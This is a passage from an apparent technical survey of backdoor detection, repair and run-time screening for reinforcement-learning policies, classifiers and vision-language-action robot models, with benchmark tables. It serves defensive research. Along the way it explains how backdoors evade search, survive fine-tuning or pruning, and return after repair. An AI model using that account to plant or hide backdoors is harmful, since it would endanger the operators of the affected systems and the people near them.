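Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, do without a trained opponent and search for the harmful sequence directly. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is a starting state, each branch is a move the adversary could make, and each path is a sequence of moves. The search repeatedly extends the tree, simulates how the suspect policy responds, and spends more of its simulations on the branches that have hurt the policy most. It looks for the sequence that maximises

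Σₜ γ^(t−1) · (−rₜ)

where rₜ is the suspect's reward at step t and γ is a factor of at most 1 that gives later steps less weight. The total reward over a run is called the return, so this amounts to searching for the lowest return.

Joint movements are continuous, so every state has infinitely many branches. The search divides the space of moves into Voronoi cells, one for each move already tried, and each cell contains the points closer to its own move than to any other tried move. With probability ω, the search draws the next move at random from the whole space. Otherwise, it draws from the cell of the most harmful move so far. Each new move adds a cell, so the cells become small around harmful moves and stay large elsewhere.

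After each simulation, the search updates its estimate Q of how much harm can follow from making move a in state s:

Q(s, a) ← −r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the moves tried there. Using the maximum instead of the average makes sense because a single harmful sequence is enough to expose a backdoor, however many similar sequences are harmless. Finally, the defender replays the worst sequences to confirm that they work reliably.

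Searching for triggers this way needs only black-box access, meaning the defender can run the policy but not see its weights, gradients or training data. The defender does need a simulator, preferably one that can return to an earlier state and try a different move. Returning to an earlier state is easy in software but hard with a real robot arm.

Chen, Chin and colleagues tested the method on both versions of Run to Goal and on a simulated mobile network. In the network, the policy assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power, and the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements from a malicious phone. They tested three grades of network backdoor, which differed in how readily the trigger activated them. The table shows how often each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 rollouts, across 500 seeds and averaged over backdoored policies.

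| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, very responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, barely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse in the ant race, so the humanoid race is a better test of a search method. Part of the gap in the humanoid race comes from the limit of 1,000 rollouts, since PolicyCleanse reached about 80% with 3,000. To find a trigger, Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulation steps in the humanoid race and 384 in the ant race, while PolicyCleanse needed 765 and 1,296.

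Even the better method missed the barely responsive backdoors about a quarter of the time. Chen, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that a tree search can't cover every sequence, and suggest repeating it with different seeds. A search that finds nothing is therefore only moderate evidence that a policy has no backdoor.

No one appears to have published an attempt to run such a search on a VLA. With no opponent whose moves could be varied, the search would change the scene, such as where objects stand, or the robot's starting pose. Pose is the better choice because it takes only a handful of joint angles to describe and would cover triggers like the one in *State Backdoor*. The running time also looks manageable. At six actions a second, OpenVLA needs 50 seconds for a 300-step rollout and about 14 hours for 1,000 rollouts, not counting the simulator. OpenVLA-OFT, which is 26 times faster, would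 need about half an hour for the same 1,000.

### Recovering a trigger from a value function

Two other methods recover triggers for single-agent policies as well as for agents in multiplayer games. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) requires more from the defender: the policy's weights, a clean copy of the environment, and the policy's value function, which is a network trained alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come.

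The method exploits a side effect of the attack. An attacker who plants a backdoor through reinforcement learning rewards the policy for taking the wrong action when the trigger is present. The value function learns from the same rewards, so it predicts a high reward whenever the trigger appears. The defender can therefore search for a small, compact change Δ to the observation s that maximises the predicted value of the policy's own action:

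Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ))

The defender then adds Δ to every observation in the clean environment, measures the reward that the policy really earns, and computes

φ = (average reward with Δ − average reward without Δ) / largest possible difference

BIRD flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. By this definition, a trigger is a change for which the value function predicts a very high return but which is disastrous in practice. In a clean policy, the value function is learned from the true rewards, so maximising its predictions should produce a change that helps or has no effect.

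Chen, Guo and colleagues tested BIRD in nine settings, each with five backdoored and five clean policies, and report F1 scores. The F1 score combines the share of flagged policies that are backdoored with the share of backdoored policies that the method flags. BIRD scored a perfect 1.0 on one cooperative combat task and 0.909 on the Atari game Qbert, where it raised one false alarm. On You Shall Not Pass it scored 0.667, the same as a detector that flagged all ten policies would score. The backdoor in that game comes from imitating recorded play rather than from rewards for wrong moves, so the value function may contain little trace of it.

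VLAs trained only to copy demonstrations usually have no value function, and a defender who receives one from the supplier has to trust that it belongs to the policy. Chen, Guo and colleagues discuss extending their method to address both problems.

### Recovering a trigger from failures

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender has only recordings of the agent running in an environment where an attacker sometimes shows the trigger, and has no clean environment. The method looks for what the failed runs have in common.

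First, an explanation model learns to predict each run's final reward and weights each time step by its contribution to that reward. The steps with the highest weights in failed runs are most likely to contain the trigger. The defender then looks for a mask that hides as much of the observation as possible at those steps without changing the agent's actions. The features left visible are the candidate trigger, and averaging them over the steps gives its appearance. In two-player games, the features describe the opponent, so the candidate trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves.

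Yuan, Guo and colleagues compared the recovered triggers with the real ones on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. SHINE scored between 0.93 and 0.998 on seven games. Neural Cleanse, which they could apply to only four of the games, scored at most 0.30. FeatureRE scored between 0.90 and 0.96. On the Atari game Pong, SHINE still scored 0.978 from only 20 failed runs and 180 successful ones.

Those 20 failures are the main drawback, because the attack has to succeed several times before the defence can begin. That may be acceptable for a simulated agent but not for a robot that works near people. The results are also in some doubt, because Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reproduce the reported performance when they tried to use SHINE as a baseline on Atari, even with the official code and advice from its first author.

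The Plan2Cleanse paper compares its method with BIRD and Neural Cleanse on Pong and Breakout, where the trigger is a small patch on the screen. The method works differently for these games. It divides each frame into 49 squares, paints over one square at a time, and records the frames in which covering exactly one of the squares changes the policy's action. Across four patch designs, that square correctly located the patch in 70% to 94% of these frames. The patch has to be on the screen already, so this method can't find a trigger before an attacker uses it.

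The comparison itself uses game scores after each defence has done its work, with the patch appearing in a fifth to a quarter of frames:

| Defence | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 16.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 6.5 |
| BIRD | 0.96 | 19.9 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 20.5 |

Without the patch, the undefended policy scored 1.00 and 22.9. The scores with each defence measure repair as much as detection, since BIRD fine-tunes the policy and Plan2Cleanse replaces suspicious actions during play, running 30 to 50 short simulated rollouts each time. Chen, Chin and colleagues kept the amount of interaction roughly comparable, giving BIRD about 30,000 steps on Pong and 50,000 on Breakout. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a run-time monitor, also uses BIRD as a baseline.

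### Clean policies that fail

All four methods rely on low reward to identify a trigger, but clean policies also have weaknesses that lower their reward. Wang, Javed and colleagues drew on earlier work that trained an opponent to beat a fixed agent with no backdoor, and PolicyCleanse does something very similar. The main difference is that PolicyCleanse lets its opponent act for only 10 to 40 steps and then makes it stand still, so the suspect policy has to fail without the opponent pushing it.

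This seems to have worked in the games tested, where none of the 50 clean agents in each game produced a false alarm. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6% in each game. Guo, Li and colleagues also found that the moves they recovered were similar to the real triggers in the humanoid games. In the ant race, the real trigger lay on the boundary between the recovered moves and ordinary ones.

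Chen, Chin and colleagues ran their whole search on clean policies and found no triggers. Adding random noise to the rewards produced no false alarms in 100,000 rollouts. They then measured how far the recovered sequences were from the planted trigger. For humanoids, the average distance was 2.5, compared with 3.7 between the planted trigger and ordinary play. For ants, the figures were 1.9 and 2.4. The search evidently finds something related to the planted backdoor, though the margin for ants is small.

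BIRD's value function should steer the search away from ordinary weaknesses. BIRD's threshold of −0.9 is a second safeguard, but it suits only very good policies. A policy that normally earns half of the available reward can't lose 90% of that available reward, and Chen, Guo and colleagues recommend a different threshold for weaker policies.

SHINE discards any candidate trigger that covers more than about 5% of the observation and retrains the policy against whatever remains, without determining whether the policy is backdoored. The rationale is that retraining does not harm a clean policy. Tests on clean agents supported this, with the largest loss in the clean environment on Breakout, where the average score fell from 27.5 to 26.3.

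SHINE's evidence can also include ordinary failures that the trigger didn't cause. In You Shall Not Pass, the backdoored agent lost about half of its games in the clean environment and 82% where the attacker was active. If ordinary losses were equally common in both, about three in five of the failures that SHINE had to explain were unrelated to the trigger. SHINE still recovered the trigger with a score of 0.93, so it seems to tolerate many unrelated failures.

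Robot policies would be a harder test than any of these. OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO was 76.5%, so about one in four rollouts would fail with no backdoor present. A defender would have to search more narrowly, for a small change that turns reliable success into reliable failure. This would require running each scene several times with and without the change, which multiplies the number of rollouts. Even then, a policy that had never seen a red mug in training might fail consistently when one appeared, and the defender couldn't tell from the reward alone whether an attacker was responsible.

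### Backdoors that keep the reward high

The search can also make the opposite error and miss a backdoor because it reduces the policy's reward too little. Guo, Li and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker whose backdoor makes the agent fail more slowly. The backdoor evaded PolicyCleanse in all four games, but the attack became much weaker, and in three of the games the trigger did hardly any damage. They conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use it. Their conclusion is reasonable if the attacker wants to win a game, but many attackers would want something that the reward doesn't measure.

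Suppose a robot is rewarded for putting the soup in the basket. GoBA's backdoor would lower that reward, because the robot delivers a box and leaves the soup behind. DropVLA's backdoor might not, if the robot drops the soup, picks it up again and finishes the task. A backdoor that made the arm swing too close to a person on the way to the basket would not lower the reward either. In such a case, PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse would have no signal to follow, BIRD would have no fall in reward to detect, and SHINE would have no failed runs to explain.

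The harm a trigger causes can also be harder to detect in some environments. In the mobile network, both PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse had more trouble finding triggers when phones were close to a base station, because the strong signal made up for the policy's bad decisions. At long range, where nothing made up for them, Plan2Cleanse found a trigger 72% of the time and PolicyCleanse 40%. A defender should therefore test a policy where mistakes have serious effects, with heavy or fragile objects and little room to recover.

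Chen, Chin and colleagues point out that the search can use any score in place of the reward, such as whether the humanoid falls. For a robot arm, the score could count how often the gripper opens while holding something, or measure how close the hand comes to a person. The gripper count would expose DropVLA's backdoor even if the robot recovered. But to choose a score, the defender has to decide in advance which harms to look for.

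## Removing a backdoor from a classifier or a policy

A defender who finds a backdoor, or strongly suspects one, can discard the model or try to repair it. Replacing a large VLA is expensive, and the obvious replacement may come from the same supplier. A repair has to change how the model responds to the trigger without damaging its skills, but the defender usually doesn't have the trigger and can check those skills only on a small clean dataset. Some methods work without the trigger by assuming that the backdoor sits in a particular part of the network. Others need the trigger or a close approximation of it.

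### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest repair is clean fine-tuning, which continues training on trusted data in the hope that the network forgets the backdoor. Clean data doesn't reinforce the backdoor, but it doesn't contradict it either. A typical neuron computes

h = max(0, w · x + b)

from its inputs x, using weights w and a constant b. If w · x + b is negative for every clean input, the neuron outputs zero. The gradients for w and b are then also zero, so fine-tuning has almost no effect on them. A backdoor that depends on such neurons can outlast a lot of clean training.

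*Fine-Pruning* (2018) introduced a repair that targets these idle neurons. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by their average activation, and removes the least active ones until accuracy on clean data starts to fall. Fine-tuning the pruned network then recovers the lost accuracy. The method completely disabled the backdoor in most of the targeted attacks in the paper. Against a traffic-sign attack in which any wrong label counts as a success, it cut the success rate from 99% to 29%. Some of the remaining 29% may be ordinary mistakes rather than effects of the backdoor.

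The paper also tested an attacker who expects pruning and keeps the backdoor out of idle neurons. Fine-pruning reduced that attacker's success on traffic signs from 90% to 37%, and fine-tuning alone worked equally well. This makes sense, because fine-tuning on clean data updates the neurons that the backdoor shares with the normal task. A defender doesn't know which kind of attacker they face, so using both pruning and fine-tuning is safer.

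Adversarial neuron pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. It relies on the effect that BAN uses for detection, where small changes to a backdoored network's weights tend to activate the backdoor even on clean images. The method gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, and chooses the masks to minimise

α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

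where L is the loss on clean data and the maximum is over small disturbances δ and ξ. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second lowers the mask of any neuron that does a lot of harm when disturbed. The defender then removes the neurons with the lowest masks.

Both kinds of pruning assume that the backdoor depends on a limited set of neurons that the normal task can do without.

### Unlearning and distillation

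Unlearning uses a recovered trigger, such as one found by Neural Cleanse. The defender adds the trigger to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the network on these images along with unmodified ones. This trains the network directly against the backdoor, wherever in the network it sits. But the recovered trigger has to activate the backdoor in much the same way as the attacker's trigger. A single recovered trigger may not be close enough, so Qiao and colleagues retrained against a distribution of them.

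Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A defender who had a clean model with the same skills could use it directly, so neural attention distillation, a method for classifiers, creates a teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored network on clean data. The original network becomes the student and learns to match the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly each region of an image activates a layer. This does little to remove the backdoor unless fine-tuning has already weakened it in the teacher.

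### Repaired classifiers can relearn the backdoor

A low attack success rate after repair doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired image classifiers using adversarial neuron pruning, three forms of fine-tuning, and unlearning with triggers recovered by BTI-DBF. All five methods reduced the attack success rate to a very low level.

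The researchers then trained each repaired network for five more passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. These were less than 1% of the poisoned images in the original attack, or fewer than 25 images for CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. The backdoor quickly returned after all five repairs. The average recovery in attack success rate was about 82% for adversarial neuron pruning and 85% for FST, one of the strongest fine-tuning methods. Clean networks given the same extra training did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired networks must have kept some trace of it.

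The only repair that lasted was unlearning with the attacker's real trigger, which Min and colleagues call exact purification. Unlearning with the triggers recovered by BTI-DBF did not last, even though it uses the same training procedure.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues examined the straight line between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones:

W(s) = (1 − s) · W_backdoored + s · W_repaired

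The backdoor works at s = 0 and fails at s = 1. According to the paper, most repairs stop too close to the region where the backdoor works, so a short period of further training moves the network back into it. Exact purification moves the weights much further away. The paper's method, path-aware minimisation, aims to do the same using recovered triggers instead of the real one. It computes gradients at a model partway along the line and applies them to the repaired model. In most of the settings tested, this kept the attack success rate low after the further training.

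A robot developer could easily repair a downloaded model and then retrain it on poisoned data, by fine-tuning it on pooled demonstrations that include a few from the attacker who planted the backdoor. Min and colleagues also found that small, image-specific changes to triggered images can reactivate the backdoor in a repaired network without any change to its weights.

### Pruning fails on networks that output numbers

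*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, which introduced the DRMGuard detector, also compares repairs on a gaze-estimation network. DRMGuard's repair is a form of unlearning. Its generator adds the recovered trigger to clean images, and the defender fine-tunes the network on both these images and the originals, all labelled with the correct gaze directions.

The table shows the network's average error in degrees when the trigger, a slight warp of the image, is present. After a good repair, the network's output should be far from the attacker's target and close to the correct answer.

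| Repair | Distance from the attacker's target | Distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 15.90 |
| DRMGuard | 15.36 | 3.29 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.96 | 4.32 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.92 | 13.13 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68 | 16.82 |

Fine-pruning did not stop an attacker who only wants the network to fail. After the repair, the network's outputs missed the attacker's target by 6.68 degrees, but they were also slightly further from the correct answers than before.

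The likely reason is that a regression network has no argmax. In a classifier, removing the few neurons that push the target class to the top can let the correct class win again. In a regression network, removing neuron k changes an output by

−wₖ · hₖ

where wₖ is the neuron's weight and hₖ its activation. This moves the answer off the attacker's target, but doesn't make it depend on where the person is looking. The remaining neurons would have to supply that information, and the trigger affects them too.

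Plain fine-tuning did much better than either kind of pruning and came within about one degree of DRMGuard. The defender had about 4,500 clean images, more than most users of a downloaded model would have. If the backdoor does involve the whole feature layer, clean training would also reach more of it than in a classifier whose backdoor neurons stay idle on clean inputs. The comparison covers only one attack, but DRMGuard's repair also worked on the other three attacks in the paper. It reduced the error under the trigger from 14.4–15.4 degrees to 2.5–3.6 degrees, close to a clean network's ordinary error of 2.4 degrees.

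These results suggest that a defender should be wary of pruning OpenVLA-OFT, which also outputs numbers directly. The success of fine-tuning may not carry over as well to a robot policy, because 4,500 photographs of faces cover the range of gaze directions far better than a policy's clean data covers the situations a robot could meet.

### Policies forget slowly

Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that clean fine-tuning weakens a policy's backdoor without removing it. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied game-playing policies that had learned a backdoor by training against a malicious opponent. The trigger was an opponent that took no action for four steps, and it made the policy do the same. In one test, the trigger worked 83.2% of the time. After 128,000 more steps of training against normal opponents, it still worked 69.5% of the time, and attacks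 still cut the policy's average score from 9.4 to 3.1.

Normal opponents probably produce the trigger too rarely for the policy to learn that its response hurts its performance. In ordinary play, the policy's four-step response occurred only 0.7% of the time.

Results are similar on two standard control tasks, Acrobot, which has discrete actions, and Pendulum, which has continuous ones. A million or more steps of further training gradually lower the attack success rate and hardly affect normal performance, but don't eliminate the backdoor. Repeatedly changing the learning rate, which helps remove backdoors from classifiers, can badly damage a policy's normal performance.

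In reinforcement learning, a defender who knows the trigger has the advantage of not needing to supply the correct action. The defender can show the policy the trigger during training and let the true reward penalise the wrong response. BIRD and SHINE both recover triggers and retrain policies against them.

Most VLA users fine-tune on clean data anyway, to adapt a model to their own robot. This can weaken a backdoor considerably. Zhou and colleagues planted backdoors in base models using BadVLA and their own attack, INFUSE, then fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations. On OpenVLA, BadVLA's average attack success rate on LIBERO was 31.7% after fine-tuning, while INFUSE's was 95.3%. On π0.5, a flow-matching model from the same family as π0, the figures were 45.2% and 85.9%. On a real robot arm, they were 36.6% and 79.8%, but these are less reliable because even a model without a backdoor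 completed only 29.3% of the tasks.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to which weights fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning changed the layers that produce actions 100 to 1,000 times more than the parts that process images and language, where INFUSE places its backdoor. When the backdoor was instead placed in the parts that change most, its success rate after fine-tuning was only 10.8%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to remove a backdoor only from weights that it changes substantially.

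*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a run-time defence, reproduced the finding that INFUSE's backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, the backdoored model completed 488 of 500 runs on LIBERO's spatial tasks without the trigger and none of 500 with it. A defender could try training the image and language parts harder, though neither paper tests this. Those parts hold most of what the model learned from large datasets, and training them on a small set of demonstrations could easily damage that knowledge.

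### Resetting and pruning weights in OpenVLA

If a backdoor survives because fine-tuning doesn't change some weights, a defender might try to restore those weights directly. Fu and colleagues tested such a method on OpenVLA. The method compares the suspect model with a clean base model, ranks the modules by how much their weights have changed, and resets the 20% that changed most.

To measure the remaining attack, they used the share of the repaired model's success that the trigger takes away:

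(success without trigger − success with trigger) / success without trigger

After the reset, BadVLA's attack success rate still averaged 99.9% across the four LIBERO suites, so the reset did practically nothing. INFUSE's averaged 60.1% but varied widely, with 20.9% on the spatial tasks and 98.9% on the suite that varies the goal. The repaired models kept at least 89% task success without the trigger, so the reset did little harm.

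Clean fine-tuning weakened BadVLA far more than INFUSE, while resetting weights weakened only INFUSE. Different groups ran the experiments on different models, but the contrast suggests that a defender shouldn't rely on either repair alone. No published test appears to combine the two repairs.

Zhou and colleagues also tried resetting 20% of modules, and INFUSE still had an attack success rate of 90.4%. Their formula differs slightly from the one above, but applying it to Fu and colleagues' results gives about 58%, so the formula can't explain the gap. The two groups may have reset different modules or used different reference models. The reference matters because a user who downloads a poisoned base model has no clean version to compare with. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the poisoned base would mostly flag the layers that the user's own training changed. A user who had a clean base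 model could fine-tune that instead.

Fine-pruning left the models in these tests almost unable to complete tasks, so attack success rate is not a useful measure for them. On the spatial tasks, the pruned INFUSE model completed none of 500 runs without the trigger present. In shorter tests on two other suites, it succeeded in one of 83 runs and none of 66. A BadVLA model repaired in a similar way succeeded in one of 144 runs.

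In the remaining, more informative suite, the pruned INFUSE model still completed 77 of 179 runs (43%) without the trigger, but none of 149 with it. Pruning destroyed more than half of the model's skill and left the backdoor working. Milder pruning might do less damage, but this result gives little reason to expect that it would remove the backdoor before it reduced the model's skill.

A classifier that loses some accuracy in pruning can recover it with brief fine-tuning. The same loss of precision harms a policy more, because small errors build up over a rollout.

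### Using the backdoored policy as its own teacher

The best repair results so far on VLAs come from *TMT*, which adds a form of distillation to its run-time detector. A backdoored policy still behaves well without the trigger, so it can supply the correct actions itself, and the defender needs no clean model or new human demonstrations.

The defender makes two copies of the backdoored policy, a frozen teacher and a student, and sets up two versions of each scene that are identical except that one contains the trigger. At each step, the teacher receives only the clean scene and outputs an action chunk, which the robot carries out in both scenes. This keeps the scenes identical apart from the trigger. If the policy chose its own actions in the triggered scene, the robot would soon be in a different position there, and the teacher's action would no longer be valid for that scene.

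Each step gives a clean observation o, a triggered observation õ and an instruction u. If π is the teacher and π′ the student, training minimises the average of

‖π′(o, u) − π(o, u)‖² + ‖π′(õ, u) − π(o, u)‖²

The first term preserves the policy's normal behaviour. The second trains the student to act in the triggered scene as the teacher does in the clean one. For a flow-matching policy, the defender would presumably have to give the teacher and student the same starting noise, or the second term would also penalise harmless variation.

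The table shows how often OpenVLA-OFT completed the user's task on LIBERO's ten long tasks, before and after the repair. The student controlled the robot throughout the tests after repair.

| Attack | Before, no trigger | Before, with trigger | After, no trigger | After, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

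After the repair, the trigger made almost no difference for any of three backdoors with very different effects. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wanted the robot to do, because the method trains the student towards the correct action rather than away from a particular wrong one.

These results don't show how the student responds to variations of the trigger, such as a different box or a patch in another position. The paper also didn't test whether the student would relearn the backdoor from a few poisoned demonstrations. Exact purification of classifiers, the closest comparison because it also trains on the real trigger, passed this relearning test.

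### Why recovering the trigger is the bottleneck

Self-distillation needs triggered observations, so the defender must already be able to reproduce the trigger. In the TMT experiments, the researchers knew each trigger because they had planted it. A real defender would start with a suspect policy and not know the trigger, and the methods for recovering triggers appear to be untested on VLAs.

A recovered trigger may also be too inaccurate for a lasting repair. Using BTI-DBF, Min and colleagues found that a classifier can pass the usual test after unlearning with a recovered trigger and still relearn the backdoor within five training passes. The problem may be worse when the trigger is a physical object, which looks different from every angle. A student that learned to ignore one picture of a red mug might still respond to the mug itself.

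One way around this is to save the camera images from any rollout that a run-time detector flags and look for an unusual object or phrase. If the trigger is physical, the defender could then stage the same scene with and without the object. Like SHINE, this method works only after an attack has happened.

The defender could also train the student on many guessed triggers, such as random patches and unfamiliar objects, with the same loss. Tao and colleagues did something similar for classifiers by retraining a network against generated patches. For a policy, this would be easy to set up in simulation, because the teacher supplies the correct actions. It is an open question whether it would cover a trigger that the defender hadn't thought of.

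The method assumes that adding the trigger leaves the correct action unchanged, which is false for some triggers even when the defender knows them. A red dot in the corner of an image doesn't change the correct action, but a box on the table may block the arm's path, and copying the action from the scene without the box would then cause a collision. In *State Backdoor*, removing the trigger means moving the arm, which changes the correct action, so the teacher has no clean scene from which to produce the correct action for the original pose.

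## Screening inputs and behaviour while the model runs

Scans can miss a backdoor and repairs can fail, so a defender may be using a model without knowing whether it is clean. Run-time screening checks the model's inputs or actions while it runs. When an attack happens, the trigger is in the input, so the defender doesn't have to search for it. But the check has to be fast, and an alarm helps little unless the system has a safe fallback.

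### Blending the input with other images

In *STRIP* (2019), Gao, Xu and colleagues rely on the fact that a typical trigger works on any image. If a defender blends a photograph of a stop sign with another photograph, a traffic-sign network could give almost any answer, but it will probably still answer "speed limit" if the stop sign carries the yellow square.

For each incoming image, the method draws N clean images at random, blends each with the input, and runs the network on all N blends. If yᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i for the n-th blend, the entropy of that prediction is

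Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and the input's score H is the average of Hₙ over the N blends. Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one class, and with ten classes it can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3. A low score suggests a trigger.

The formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend separately, although Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predictions across blends. A network that gave every blend a different label with high confidence would score close to zero. The method works because a classifier's predictions for blends of two clean images are usually uncertain.

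To set the threshold, the defender computes H for clean inputs, fits a normal distribution to the values, and chooses a false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one CIFAR-10 network, clean inputs had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold was about 0.27.

With 100 blends per input, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images in each test on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Its weakest result was on handwritten digits with a nine-pixel square trigger, where it detected 98.15% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 99.25% at 3%. It also worked on a trigger covering the whole image and on a network with a separate trigger for each of its ten classes, both of which are difficult for Neural Cleanse.

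Source-specific triggers are a weakness, probably because blending in an image from another class can switch the trigger off. In a test with such triggers, clean and triggered inputs still had different entropies, but a defender would need triggered examples to use the difference. An adaptive attacker can also make the entropies similar. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the entropies of clean inputs rose above 3.0, which a defender could notice when setting the threshold.

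STRIP can also fail when the trigger differs from image to image. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it against one such attack on CIFAR-10 in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. Its ROC-AUC for telling triggered inputs from clean ones was 0.28, which is worse than guessing. Their own method, TeCo, corrupts the input in 15 ways, such as adding noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption, it records the level at which the network's label changes, or 6 if it never does. A clean image's label tends to change at similar levels for all kinds of corruption, whereas a trigger withstands some kinds and stops working under others. TeCo therefore flags an image when the standard deviation of its 15 levels is high.

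TeCo averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.943 across seven attacks and five datasets, and it needs only the network's labels and no clean data. However, choosing a threshold without clean data reduces accuracy, which was about 79% with a fixed threshold of 1. One adaptive attack lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and still succeeded 92% of the time, but the ROC-AUC was 0.91 under the same attack on two other datasets.

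### Measuring spread when there are no classes

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP beyond images but still relies on the entropy of predicted classes. OpenVLA's 256 bins would allow a defender to compute an entropy for each action number. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 output no probabilities, so the natural substitute is the spread of the predicted actions. If aⱼ(xₙ) is the j-th action number that the policy predicts for the n-th blend, and āⱼ is its average over the blends, the spread is

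sⱼ = √[(1/N) Σₙ (aⱼ(xₙ) − āⱼ)²]

Unlike STRIP's score, this does measure disagreement between blends.

In an invented example with one joint, the spread on clean inputs averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so flagging inputs with a spread below about 0.18 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A backdoor that always outputs the same joint movement, such as one that freezes the arm, gives a spread of 0.02, well below the threshold. A backdoor that redirects the robot to another object, as GoBA does, gives a spread of 0.28. The robot's movements still depend on the input, which blending changes, so they vary almost as much as usual. If this spread also has a standard deviation of 0.05, the detector would catch only about 3% of the redirected inputs, compared with the 1% of clean inputs it flags by mistake.

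The screen would also miss the constant-offset attack by An and colleagues, which defeats DRMGuard's variance term in the same way. BadVLA's incoherent movements might increase the spread, so a defender would want both an upper and a lower threshold.

Clean robot behaviour would cause false alarms too. While a robot carries an object, its gripper should stay closed whatever the background, so a near-zero spread in the gripper output is correct. The defender would need a separate threshold for each phase of the task and a way to recognise the phase during use. Blends of two camera images are also unlike anything in the policy's training data, so its responses to them may be too erratic for a steady baseline. For a flow-matching policy, the defender also has to keep the starting noise fixed.

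TeCo is harder to adapt because it relies on the level of corruption at which the predicted label changes, and continuous actions have no labels. No single tolerance for changes in the action could replace the label, since a tolerance suited to moving across an empty table is too loose for inserting a plug.

### The cost of repeated policy calls

These methods run the model many times for each decision. On a small traffic-sign network, ten blends added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction. OpenVLA takes about a sixth of a second per action, so the original call and ten blends, run one after another, would take 1.8 seconds. TeCo's worst case of 75 extra calls would bring the total to nearly 13 seconds.

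Running the copies in parallel reduces the delay but needs more computing power on or near the robot. Action chunks also help, because one check per chunk is enough. OpenVLA-OFT should need roughly a twentieth of a second for a chunk of eight actions, so eleven calls would take a little over half a second. The robot would have to wait for the result before moving, because DropVLA's backdoor opens the gripper almost at once and an alarm half a second after the movement would come too late.

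### Removing the trigger from the observation

Another approach filters every observation and calls the policy only once for each. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that clean observations hardly vary in some directions and that the trigger lies entirely in those directions. Their defence removes those directions from each observation before passing it to the policy. It raises no alarm and doesn't change the policy.

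The defender first runs the suspect policy in a clean environment and collects n observations s, each a vector of D numbers. From these, the defender computes the covariance and finds its eigenvectors u₁, …, u_D, ordered from the direction of greatest variation to the least. The first d directions form the safe subspace, and the projection onto it is

P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_d u_dᵀ

During use, the policy receives Ps instead of s. If the attacker adds a trigger f that lies entirely outside the safe subspace, then Pf = 0 and P(s + f) = Ps, so the policy receives the same input as it would without the trigger.

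Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on what the defence can cost. Let V* be the expected total reward of the best policy without the trigger, and V that of the filtered policy with it. With enough clean samples, it is very likely that

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_(d+1) + … + λ_D) + ε

where each λ is the variance of clean observations along one discarded direction, and γ again discounts later rewards. L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes. The first term is the price of discarding real information, and more data doesn't reduce it. The second, ε, comes from estimating the subspace, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

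The bound can easily be too loose to help. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so with γ = 0.99 the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. But the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the first term is below 100 only if L times the square root is below 0.01. The guarantee is useful mainly when clean observations have almost no variation in the discarded directions.

The proof mainly requires that no part of the trigger lies in the safe subspace. It also requires discrete actions, a policy that performs optimally without the trigger, and clean observations that stay within a fixed range along the discarded directions. Triggered observations may occasionally be large, but not on average.

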